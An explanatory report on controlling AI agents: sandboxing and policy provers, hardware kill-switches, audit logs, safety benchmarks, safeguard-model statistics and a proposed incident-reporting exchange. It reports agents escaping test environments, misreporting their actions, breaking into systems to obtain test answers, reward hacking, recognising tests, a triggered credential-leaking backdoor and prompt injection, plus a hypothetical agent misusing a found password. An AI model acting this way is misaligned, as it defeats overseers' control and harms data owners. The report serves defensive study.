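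Cedar can also compare two sets of policies. It translates them into logical formulas and passes these to a solver, a program that searches for a request that one set would allow and the other deny. If the solver proves that no such request exists, the two sets are equivalent. Cutler and colleagues give an example in which someone rewrites the rules of a to-do list application and accidentally stops interns from seeing their own lists. The solver finds an intern's request that the old rules allow and the new rules deny. In the paper's experiments, checks of this kind took about 75 milliseconds on average.

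OpenShell has its own policy format and a similar component called the policy prover. An organisation sets a limit on what its agents may ever do, and the prover checks whether a proposed policy stays within it. If it does not, the prover identifies a specific action that would exceed the limit (Nvidia, *OpenShell*). *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) links the approach to earlier work at Amazon on proving facts about permissions in cloud services.

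None of these methods can show that a policy is right. If an employee puts a celebrity's closed claim in the folder of open claims, the agent can read it, and all seven of Cedar's proofs still hold. The prover has the same limit, because people choose the ceiling and may set it too high. It also checks only "modeled permissions", so it misses any route to the data that nobody included in the model.

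Nvidia has tested the prover together with an AI reviewer. In ten half-hour sessions and two two-hour sessions, agents tried to gain permission to change a protected collection of code. The reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that would have granted that permission, Biometric Update reported. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent changed the code.

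The result supports backing up an AI reviewer, which can be wrong, with a fixed check. It is weaker evidence that the whole system is safe, because Nvidia ran the experiment on its own product, with one target. Even if the sessions were alike and independent, twelve successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of about one in five.

### At the edge of the sandbox

OpenShell puts each agent in a sandbox with its own supervisor, a program that runs outside the sandbox and checks what the agent tries to send. A gateway manages many sandboxes and distributes their policies. The customer file is on another server, so the agent has to go through the supervisor to read it:

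1. A program in the sandbox tries to contact the customer database. It has no other route to the network, so the request goes to the supervisor.
2. The supervisor checks the program, the destination, the type of request and the exact address against the policy.
3. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor adds the real password or key, which the agent never holds.
4. The database returns the file, and OpenShell records the decision.

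The supervisor can let the agent read from a service while blocking changes through the same connection, so the agent could summarise the customer's record but not edit it. When the agent sends the summary, the supervisor makes the same checks for the mail service.

Other rules control what happens inside the sandbox. A sample policy in Nvidia's *About Sandboxes* lets an agent read three system folders but write only to its working folder and a folder for temporary files. OpenShell enforces such rules with Landlock, a feature of the Linux operating system's core, or kernel. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock*, a program can add restrictions to itself but cannot remove them, and every program it starts inherits them. An agent therefore cannot escape these rules merely by writing and running a new program.

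Companies can weaken these protections with the wrong settings. Nvidia's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* lists every control with its default and the risk of relaxing it. In NemoClaw, Nvidia's package built around OpenShell, the default blocks every outgoing connection that the policy does not list, but an administrator in a hurry may list too many destinations. OpenShell also has an audit mode for observing violations without blocking them, which is useful while a company is writing its policy but risky if left on afterward.

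Defaults can improve as a product matures. The *NVIDIA OpenShell* entry in Agent Security Index, an independent directory of security tools, notes that from version 0.1.6, released on 27 October, a gateway will not start until someone sets up a way to verify who is connecting to it. Companies on older versions do not get that protection.

Strict settings can instead burden people with requests for approval. An agent that meets a block can propose a policy change for a person to approve. Salesforce has connected OpenShell to its messaging service Slack so that managers can accept or reject these proposals there. Nvidia concedes that constant approvals amount to babysitting the agent. Nvidia (2026) says one rack of its servers can run more than 11,000 agent environments at once. If each agent asked for one change a day and each decision took a person one minute, the decisions would take more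 than 180 hours a day. A company running that many agents would have to employ a large staff, automate the approvals or grant broad permissions in advance.

Even with perfect settings, an agent can do harm through actions it is permitted to take. The insurer's agent is allowed to read the file and write to the claims team. If it attributes another person's accident to customer 4821, it has broken no rule, but the colleague may refuse a valid claim. The Indian Express' *Amid calls for ‘pacing,’ a new Nvidia safety tool* (2026) points out that the platform does not by itself stop a model from making mistakes or behaving deceptively. Narrow permissions can't ensure that the agent's summary is accurate, but they do limit the damage, because an agent that can write only to the claims team cannot send customer data to a stranger.

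### Stopping an agent from separate hardware

When something goes wrong, the company has to stop the agent, remove its access and repair what it has done. Stopping it is the easiest part, since OpenShell's gateway can shut down each sandbox. Short-lived credentials limit how long stolen access lasts. The company can restore altered data if it kept a copy, but it can't recall a message that a colleague has already read, so actions that can't be undone need a check beforehand.

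Nvidia designed Sentry, a program that can stop AI agents, to keep working even if an agent takes over the main computer. Sentry runs on a BlueField-4 data processing unit, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) explains that in Nvidia's design for large systems, this processor sits between the agent and its model. There, Sentry can inspect requests and responses, check the agent's identity and cut the agent off.

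In the insurance example, Sentry would detect the agent sending the file's text to the model and receiving the summary. If the agent then tried to contact a system outside its boundary, Nvidia says Sentry could isolate it within milliseconds. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* noted that few details were available on what this speed means in practice. A fast reaction helps only after the system has recognised a violation, and a false summary sent to an approved recipient looks the same as a true one.

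Hardware can also protect files and an agent's memory. Nvidia's DOCA Vault is meant to let only authorised AI programs open a given file. Red Hat's confidential containers use hardware to protect a running program even if someone has compromised another agent. Red Hat released them as a technology preview, before the product was finished.

Sentry is optional, and many companies will not be able to use it. At launch it ran only on Nvidia's servers, whereas OpenShell works on processors from several makers. Sentry is also a reference design, which partners have to turn into working systems. A company that runs OpenShell alone still has a boundary outside the agent, but it must trust the computer that runs both OpenShell and the agent.

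Nvidia claims that its software could have stopped the Hugging Face break-in in July, according to The Free Press Journal. This is plausible if every agent runs behind a correctly configured boundary, but OpenAI already had its own sandboxes. The claim would be more convincing if independent researchers had rebuilt OpenAI's setup and tested Nvidia's tools in it.

### Reading the record afterwards

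An agent's own account of its work is poor evidence, so a reliable record has to come from outside the agent. Nvidia noted when it launched the platform that some agents in the recent escapes from test environments had misreported what they had done. OpenShell logs every decision to allow or deny an action. For the insurance request, the log should show that the agent opened one customer's file and then contacted the mail service. It would also show that the agent was working for the clerk if it were combined with IBM's distinction between subject and actor.

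Such a log shows what happened but rarely why. Uber's tool reconstructs both, but if it flagged only one in a thousand of the company's roughly 200,000 daily sessions, people would have about 200 cases a day to examine. Sentry can provide further evidence by inspecting the reasoning that an agent exchanges with its model. This may reveal a bad plan before the agent carries it out, though a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect what produced its behaviour.

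The speed of AI agents makes their actions harder to review. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that agents can have broad access to systems and data, and that rapid autonomous activity can hide unexpected behaviour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*. Even a complete log is of limited value if no one reads it until hours after the agent has acted.

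### Systems outside the boundary

Once the summary reaches the colleague's mailbox, the agent's sandbox no longer controls it. The colleague may forward it or use another agent that has no sandbox. The insurer can also put rules on its mail service and databases, which is what the Alliance means by enforcement "at the affected system". Those rules can stop a bad request even from an agent that the insurer did not know about, but they do not apply to other companies' systems.

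Outsiders have the least power to confine an AI agent. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent on a routine research task had gained unauthorised access to a government website and non-public files, The Indian Express reported. The government could make its website harder to enter, but only OpenAI, which was running the agent, could put it in a sandbox.

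## Shared tests, risk categories and safeguard models

A sandbox cannot make a model summarize accurately or ignore a malicious letter in a customer's file. To measure how often a model fails at such tasks, someone has to test it on many cases. A company that does this alone has to invent the cases and cannot compare its results with anyone else's. Shared tests solve both problems if people agree on the cases and on what counts as a failure.

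Model Risk Bench, the suite that Nvidia released on 1 December 2026, covers the whole cycle of testing and retraining. Developers agree on a list of risks, write test cases for them, run models on the cases, score the answers and publish the scores. They then retrain the models in the areas that scored badly and test them again. Every step involves human choices, which can change a model's score as much as the model itself does.

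### Agreeing on the risks

The list of risks behind Model Risk Bench comes from a paper on open-weight models that Microsoft and Nvidia published in October. Scovetta (2026) introduced the paper on Microsoft's security blog in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. The list has five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias. These contain 30 narrower types of risk, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). The list is on GitHub, where anyone can propose a revision, but outsiders could do so only after Microsoft and Nvidia had settled the first version.

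The five headings of the Enterprise Model Risk Management Taxonomy suit businesses, as its name suggests. They are useful to a bank that wants to know whether a model leaks customer data. A government worried about biological weapons, or about agents that escape their operators' control, would probably have chosen different ones.

A shared taxonomy of risks makes test results comparable, but no taxonomy suits everyone, and adopters also take on its omissions. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, runs its own benchmark because a general test would miss some requests that are harmful in a local context. The benchmark, *Responsible AI Bench*, covered 79 models when the agency last ran it in August 2026. It also tests whether models' answers reflect the limits of their knowledge and whether models treat demographic groups fairly.

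### Writing the cases in pairs

A model that refused every request would never give a harmful answer, but it would be useless, so good tests include harmless requests as well as harmful ones. For example, a test might check that a model refuses to write an email that tricks bank employees into revealing their passwords, but agrees to write a training email that teaches them to spot such a trick.

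Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark on national security and public safety, has more than 1,010 expert-written prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, each paired with a harmless counterpart. Models get one score for how readily they produce harmful material and another for how often they refuse harmless requests. The published ranking uses the first score and puts the second in brackets, so a reader who looks only at the order can mistake an overcautious model for a good one.

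A cruder mistake is to refuse any request that contains an alarming word. Programmers say "killing" a process to mean stopping a program, and a model that reacts to the verb may refuse to help. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes 450 prompts designed to detect this mistake, which mix harmless questions that sound dangerous with questions that are dangerous. The lab classes the test as saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the better models.

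### Running the models and scoring the answers

Several open tools take care of sending the prompts and collecting the answers:

- **garak**, Nvidia's scanner, is a collection of probes and detectors. A probe sends the model a family of attacks, and a detector examines the answers for signs that one worked.
- **PyRIT**, from Microsoft, is better suited to long attacks. It can put a second model in the attacker's role, which reads each refusal and rewrites the request.
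- **Inspect**, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is a general framework. The tester supplies the cases, the procedure by which the model works on them and the method of scoring, and Inspect can also run agents in a sandbox.

These tools let another laboratory repeat a test, but only if it knows the exact settings. For example, HarmBench has 400 requests on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical harm, and its original version combines them with 16 kinds of attack. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* presents results from a Stanford version that instead puts each request to the model directly and uses a different program to grade the replies. A model could easily pass the direct version and fail the original, and both results would appear under the name HarmBench. The direct version is also saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish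 well between them.

Grading is difficult because harmful answers rarely contain a telltale word. A program that searches for "I can't help with that" would count an answer as safe if it opened with that sentence and then gave harmful instructions anyway. Scale AI uses a panel of language models as judges and gives them a separate marking guide for each prompt. This works better than searching for keywords, but the judges also make mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of good answers, a perfect model will appear to fail 2% of the time, and the judge's scores can't distinguish that model from one that fails slightly more often.

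### Retraining and testing again

Model Risk Bench extends to retraining, while most benchmarks only score models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* names tests for insecure code, harmful behaviour and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A company whose model wrote insecure code could train it on better examples and then repeat the test.

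Cisco, one of the partners, contributed models and tools for checking code, detecting suspicious tool calls, protecting personal information and tracing where a model came from, according to IT之家's *助力 AI 管控*. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, is developing a monitor with Nvidia that is meant to recognise harmful intentions from a model's internal numerical activity before the model answers. Operators could then step in at a specific point instead of relying on the model to refuse.

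The second test is informative only if it includes cases that were not used in training. Otherwise the model may have learned the answers to 200 questions about insecure code without writing safer code in general. The developer also has to rerun the tests in the other categories. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), a summary of the International AI Safety Report, mentions a model that produced unsafe instructions on unrelated subjects after researchers trained it to give insecure coding advice. If bad training can affect unrelated subjects, a developer cannot assume that a correction will affect only the category it was meant for.

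### Who publishes the scores

An outside company runs the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, the public ranking that uses the taxonomy. This avoids part of the problem with a ranking published by Nvidia, which would have little credibility because Nvidia makes its own models. The index covers open-weight and closed models. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Nvidia as saying that the index tests models with harmful and legitimate requests, to help teams check that stronger safeguards "preserve useful model behavior".

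Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on the same day as Model Risk Bench. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, 12 of which Gray Swan developed with Nvidia. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has published a policy on conflicts of interest. Others may reuse the results if they credit the source. The company also conducts private evaluations for AI laboratories, so it may be ranking some of its own customers.

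Two of the tracker's tests concern agents. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. The other measures how easily prompt injection succeeds. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reported these rates:

| Test | Low failure rates | High failure rates |
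|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, in 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%; Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 4.1% | Grok 4.7 50.9%; Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| Prompt injection, within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% | Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7%; Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |

Google has models at both ends of the table, so there is no sensible answer to which developer is safest. Even a buyer asking about a particular model needs to know what it will be used for. Prompt injection is the more urgent test for the insurer because its agent reads letters from strangers.

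A failure rate also means little without the number of attempts behind it. If each attack had the same independent chance of success, a model breached 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks would be breached by about 17% of single attacks, and Gemini 4 Argon's rate would drop from 2.3% to under 0.2%. Real attacks are not independent, since an attacker learns from each failure, so these figures are only illustrative.

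Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones. Part of the gap could arise because outsiders may have to test a closed model with a safeguard model in front of it, while an open-weight model may be tested without one. The comparison is still fair for a company that plans to download a model and run it without further protection. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, made a similar point when explaining why such a company needs to know how a model behaves by default.

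Nvidia, Gray Swan's partner, has the worst rate in the table, which is good evidence that the partnership did not produce a flattering result. It is weaker evidence about the 12 joint benchmarks, because Gray Swan lists prompt injection separately from them. Those 12 cover cybersecurity, data protection, content safety, interaction between people and AI, and bias, which are the five categories of the taxonomy by Nvidia and Microsoft. Model Risk Bench, the Safety Index and most of the tracker are therefore based on one view of which risks matter to a business. If a model scored well on all three, that would be weaker confirmation than good scores on three scoreboards with separate origins.

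The AILuminate benchmark comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes an open process for developing the benchmark. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad specialist advice, and gives each system one of five grades.

MLCommons warns in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* that the first version tests only the listed hazards, uses artificial prompts and covers only single exchanges. A good grade means that a system's risk is similar to or lower than that of a set of reference models available today, so a system can earn one even when every model is poor. The tracker's results show why testing only single exchanges is a serious limitation, since Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained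 pressure.

### What a thousand clean answers prove

Suppose a model gets through 1,000 test requests without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may simply not have come up. If the rate is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of 1,000 clean answers is

(1 − *p*)^1000.

The chance of passing the test falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. A model with a failure rate above 0.3% would therefore pass less than one time in 20, and statisticians call 0.3% the 95% upper bound. Dividing three by the number of clean trials approximates this bound.

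A popular service can receive a million requests of the tested kind, and a bound of 0.3% would allow up to 3,000 failures among them. To bring the bound down to one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. This is feasible for short questions with an automatic grader, but far harder for agent tasks that take several hours each.

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, reported on its search for universal jailbreaks in AI models. It defined these as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. It tested each model with 1,000 attacks assembled at random from more than 60 public techniques, and another 500 guided by experts. It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two models, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, both of which now have successors.

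The 1,000 random attacks give the same bound of 0.3%, but only for attacks that FAR.AI's software could have assembled. The 500 expert attacks are not a random sample, so they add useful evidence but no similar bound. The results also depend on the definition of a universal jailbreak. An attack that worked on half of the requests in a field would not have counted, though it might have been enough for someone with a single dangerous question. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) accordingly describes the group's accompanying standard for safeguards as "a floor, not a ceiling".

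The trials also have to be independent. Asking 100 questions ten times each gives less information than asking 1,000 different questions, because a model that handles a question well once will probably do so again. In the tracker's reward-hacking test, one failure in 25 runs would be 4%, so a rate of 0.8% implies that Gray Swan repeated the scenarios or gave partial marks. Even with no failures on 25 independent scenarios, the upper bound on the failure rate for new scenarios of the same kind would be about 11%.

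Small differences at the top of such a ranking therefore deserve little attention. Gray Swan's announcement gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for the five OpenAI and Anthropic models it names, and it lists different versions of OpenAI's models from the one in the press reports. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is much too large to be due to sampling error.

### Failures that ordinary questions miss

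All of these calculations assume that real requests resemble the test. A backdoor breaks this assumption because it is a behaviour deliberately trained into a model to appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. The security company ProjectDiscovery built one into an open-weight model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and a rented processor. When the model ran as a coding agent and the trigger appeared in its input, it disclosed the project's credentials.

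Testing a model with three million prompts would not reveal such a backdoor unless one of them happened to contain the trigger. Microsoft and Nvidia acknowledge this in the paper behind the taxonomy: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." They advise companies to check a model's digital signature before testing it. This rules out tampering between the developer and the company, but not a backdoor that the original developer planted or missed.

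A test result can also stop being valid even if no one has planted anything in the model. The same paper warns that fine-tuning an open-weight model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its protections without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks. Someone using a compressed copy may notice no difference and may still rely on the original model's safety score.

Few developers allow for this. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed evaluation practices for open-weight models and reviewed 37 families of such models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four practices checked, and most met none. Model Risk Bench could improve these numbers by giving small teams a ready-made set of tests, but a developer who tests only the original file will still miss what happens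 to the copies.

### Leaked questions and models that notice the test

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which can include public tests. A model may then have memorized the right response to a question that was supposed to be new. To guard against this, Fortress publishes only 500 of its prompts and keeps others private for the ranking. Model Risk Bench is available on GitHub, so outsiders can examine it, but developers can also train on it, deliberately or not.

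A model may score well on public test questions because it has memorised them. Keeping them private helps prevent this, but outsiders then have to trust the people who wrote them, and a bad question can go unnoticed for years because nobody else has seen it. Testers can check for leaks by writing new questions of the same difficulty and comparing a model's scores on the two sets. A model that does much better on the old questions has probably seen them. Gray Swan gets a steady supply of new material from its Arena, where more than 23,000 people compete to get past models' defences.

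Agents with access to the internet can also fetch the answers during the test, as OpenAI's agents tried to do at Hugging Face in July. Keeping the questions private would not have prevented that break-in, because the agents were trying to get the private answers. A benchmark for agents therefore needs a secure sandbox as much as good questions.

The July incident is also the best-documented case in 2026 of models adjusting their behavior to how they would be graded. Many of the agents kept working after they had found the answer, to satisfy the grading program. Behavior that depends on expected grading is poor evidence of how a model would act on ungraded tasks.

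A model that recognises a test might behave well only until the test ends. Suppose it recognises 800 of 1,000 trials as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 200 are then evidence of its normal conduct, and if they are also clean, the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour is about 1.5% instead of 0.3%. Testers would not know to use the higher figure unless they could tell which trials the model had recognised. Making tests more realistic helps, for instance by using the files and tools of a real workplace. Reading the model's written reasoning may also help, but the summary of the International AI Safety Report cautions that a model that detects monitoring may hide risky reasoning and still produce unsafe outputs.

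Goodfire's monitor, which is still in development, would be valuable if it works, because a model has less control over its internal activity than over its words. But like everyone else trying to detect bad intentions in models, its makers will need examples of models known to have had them to show that it works.

### Safeguard models and the arithmetic of rare events

Since no test can rule out failures, many operators also use a safeguard model to screen requests and answers while the system is running. The operator decides how to handle anything it flags, for example by refusing the request, passing the case to a person, or letting it through and logging it.

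Open safeguard models bring this protection to companies that run open-weight models themselves. Meta's Llama Guard, an early example, labels a conversation safe or unsafe and, if it is unsafe, gives the category of harm. Its third version used the hazard categories of MLCommons, so a company could test a model and screen its traffic with nearly the same list. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard with help from ROOST. The operator gives this model a written policy along with the material to judge, and it reasons about whether the material breaks the policy. A company can change its rules by editing the policy, without retraining the safeguard, but the reasoning takes more computing time.

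In March, as part of a larger release, Nvidia introduced safeguard models in its Nemotron family that check both text and images for unsafe content (NVIDIA, 2026). Speed matters for all such models because the user waits while they run. At the December conference, Nvidia said that CrowdStrike had cut one security decision model's running time to 50 milliseconds by moving it to new hardware (MarketBeat, *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*).

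Accuracy is harder to improve and interpret. For example, a service might receive 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and use a safeguard model that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one in 100 of the flagged requests are harmful, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one. Even a safeguard model that wrongly flags only a small share of harmless requests therefore raises far more false alarms than correct ones. Testers can easily overlook this if half of their test cases are harmful, because about 99% of the same model's alarms would then be correct.

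The operator can make the safeguard less sensitive. If it wrongly flagged only one harmless request in 10,000, there would be about 100 false alarms and nearly half of all alarms would be real. In practice it would also miss more than five of the harmful requests. Most services would accept the extra misses if the requests were for insults, but if they were for instructions to make a biological weapon, even five misses may be too many.

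A second safeguard can re-examine whatever the first one flags. If it were just as accurate and made its mistakes independently, about 90 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones would remain flagged. But safeguards trained on similar examples tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is usually smaller. Requiring both to agree also means that an attacker needs to fool only one. Operators who worry more about misses than false alarms can instead block whatever either safeguard flags, but attackers can still get through. The International AI Safety Report found that layered protections could fail when someone wrote prompts to defeat each filter in turn, and that attackers who had ten attempts succeeded about half the time.

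Some users trigger more false alarms than others. Most of a bank's customers will never mention malicious code, while a security team may discuss it all day. This is how Hugging Face's investigators were locked out of the models they first turned to. Heavy users also trigger more false alarms because they send more requests. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, and again assuming independent errors, someone who sends 100 harmless requests has a 63% chance of triggering at least one. A service that suspended accounts after a single flag would soon suspend most of its regular users.

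## Exchanging reports of incidents and near misses

Some failures get past every test and safeguard and are discovered only when an AI agent in use does something wrong. The company running the agent can repair the fault, but other companies with the same fault learn nothing unless someone tells them. Aviation had this problem in 1974, when an airliner descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing, but their company had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) so that such warnings reach everyone. Pilots and air traffic controllers use it to report mistakes and close calls in confidence.

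ASRS is the model for the Alliance's Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which does not exist yet. *What Is SAFE?*, an explainer from the security company Secure.com, noted in August 2026 that nobody could file a report and that the draft had no launch date. In late November *SAFE Explained*, from the security company Mitiga, still called the scheme "proposed". The Alliance does not appear to have announced an adopted text or a first report by the beginning of December.

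When someone finds a flaw in ordinary software, the flaw gets a public identifier and the maker issues a patch. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that this system for spreading warnings works badly for agents, because when a model finds and uses access it should not have had, there may be nothing to patch and no fixed pattern to search for. Other companies need to know what the agent did and which controls failed to stop it.

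### What members would have to report

According to Axios, SAFE's members would have to report an AI system that

- accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation,
- breaches confidential information, or
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so.

A company would have to report its agent's attack on a real system regardless of the company's intentions, even if it had believed the agent was working in a simulation. This requirement would have covered the attacks by Anthropic's models during misconfigured evaluations.

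Members would also report certain near misses. Krell expects these to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails to cross it never makes the news. A successful break-in usually has a victim who may disclose it, as Hugging Face did in July.

The three kinds of incident leave out much of what can go wrong inside a company. If the insurer's agent from the earlier example wrote a false summary that led a colleague to refuse a valid claim, none of the three descriptions would fit. Brandon James Allen, who heads cyber defence at Mitiga, wants SAFE to go beyond harm to third parties, since most AI activity happens within a company's own systems. He adds that an incident is sometimes something the AI failed to do. A wider scope would yield more lessons, but also many more reports to read.

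After an incident, members would have to preserve nine categories of evidence, according to TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026). These include the prompts, a step-by-step trace of the agent's work, its tool calls, its identity and permissions, and any human approvals. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that he thinks of the harness as the flight recorder because it has visibility into everything the agent does. Flight recorders are built to survive a crash, but an agent that takes control of its environment may be able to alter the harness's record.

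Investigators need incident records because they often cannot reproduce a failure. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, one finding of a NIST workshop held in May 2026 with more than 400 participants was that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of 50, an investigator who repeats the task 20 times has about a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong. Participants also called for common formats for documenting incidents, without which it is hard to compare one company's records with another's.

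### Five deadlines

The draft sets five separate deadlines for warning the people at risk, informing SAFE and informing the public. Cybersecurity Dive and Axios each reported some of them, and TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* lists them all.

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Warns the affected organisation |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers of a credible exposure of their data |
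| Four business days | Sends SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Gives an update on repairs |

The deadline for telling the people at risk comes first. If a company discovers a leak on a Friday evening, it should tell its customers by Monday evening, while its report to SAFE is not due until Thursday. The public report is the easiest to postpone, because its 30-day limit is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". A company that expects a lawsuit could cite legal constraints to delay it for a long time.

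Shorter deadlines would not necessarily be better. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, advises against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. SAFE's first report is only preliminary, so a member could file it before knowing the cause.

### From first alert to detection rule

Suppose that SAFE is running and the insurer has joined. It uses an agent to check repair bills against garages' online records.

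1. On Monday at 9 a.m. the agent reaches a garage's website, which asks for a password. It finds one in an old email in the claim file, logs in and downloads the records of 300 other customers. The size of the download sets off an alert.
2. An analyst stops the agent and saves the evidence. The trace shows that the model proposed using the password, the harness passed it on and no rule prevented it.
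3. The insurer phones the garage, which changes the password. The two companies agree on who will write to the 300 customers, who should hear by 9 a.m. on Thursday.
4. By Friday the insurer sends SAFE its initial report. The agent entered another organisation's system without authorisation, so the insurer has to report it even if the agent treated the password as part of its instructions.
5. SAFE's analysts examine the model, safeguards, tools, monitoring and human decisions involved. They find similar reports from a bank and a travel agency whose agents ran on different models. The common weakness is therefore probably in the controls around the models.
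6. SAFE publishes a detection rule and a test, without naming the three companies.
7. Within 30 days the insurer publishes a preliminary account, unless one of the constraints applies. Within 90 days it gives an update on its repairs.

The detection rule could be very short:

```
when an agent submits a password or key:
    if the operator did not issue it to that agent:
        block the login
        alert the security team
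```

This rule would be easy to apply in OpenShell, where any password an agent supplies is suspicious because agents do not hold passwords. In other systems, it might also block passwords that users had deliberately given the agent, so each company would have to adapt the rule.

For the test, a developer could hide a decoy password in a document and give an agent a task that it cannot finish without logging in. The agent passes if it stops and asks for access. In a second version, the operator issues the password properly, and the agent fails if it refuses to use it. The draft envisages outputs like this test. Besides tests and detection rules, the Linux Foundation mentions machine-readable policies, reference configurations and guidance on responding to incidents.

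If the garage had changed its password a week earlier, the login would have failed and nobody would have lost any data. The other companies could have learned just as much from this near miss. But the garage might never have noticed the attempt, and only the insurer could have reported it.

### How SAFE differs from its model

A pilot who files an Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) report sends it to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes the details that identify people and returns the part of the form with the pilot's name on it as proof of filing. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does punish pilots, waives its penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot filed within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations or repeat offenders. Mitiga says ASRS has received roughly two million reports, and TinyFish says the system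 has never exposed a reporter's identity.

| | ASRS | SAFE, as drafted |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals, such as pilots and controllers | Member organisations |
| Who receives reports | NASA, which does not regulate aviation | The exchange itself; the draft recommends independent governance |
| Confidentiality | NASA removes identifying details and does not keep names | Confidential reports; removing identities is a principle without a working system |
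| Protection from penalties | Limited waiver by the FAA | None |
| What the reporter publishes | Nothing | A preliminary factual report, when appropriate |

SAFE has no equivalent of NASA so far. SiliconANGLE reported that the Alliance would analyse the reports, and the Alliance's members include companies that sell to, buy from and compete with one another. A board with independent members could appoint outside analysts and stop Alliance members from reading each other's raw reports. The draft's call for neutral governance would allow this, but a company would want to know who will read its report before deciding whether to disclose a mistake.

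Confidentiality is harder to provide for AI companies than for pilots. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a name usually hides the person. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so readers of an anonymous account of hundreds of agents escaping from a cyber test could narrow its source to a handful of companies. SAFE could delay publication until it had several similar cases, as in the insurer's example, but the delay would leave other companies exposed for longer. The member's 30-day report also limits how long its identity can stay secret.

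The largest difference is protection from penalties. Under the draft, regulators and affected parties "retain their legal rights", according to TinyFish. Copying the aviation waiver would cover the failed login, but probably not the download of 300 records, which is closer to an accident. The FAA's waiver does not stop private lawsuits either. Pilots are safer from those mainly because NASA does not keep their names.

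Nvidia's flight-recorder comparison also combines two separate parts of aviation safety. ASRS relies on people's written accounts of what went wrong. After a serious accident in the United States, a different agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, reads the flight recorders, and the airline must take part in the investigation. SAFE would do both jobs, which would let analysts check a company's account against the evidence, but companies may be less frank about near misses with the people who investigate their worst failures.

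### Reports between laboratories and from outsiders

The companies best placed to report frontier incidents already have a channel of their own, the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. The slides from the NIST workshop list three kinds of information that the Forum's members share:

- Vulnerabilities and weaknesses are flaws in models that someone could exploit, such as jailbreaks or data that an attacker has planted in the training set.
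- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons or advanced cyber attacks.

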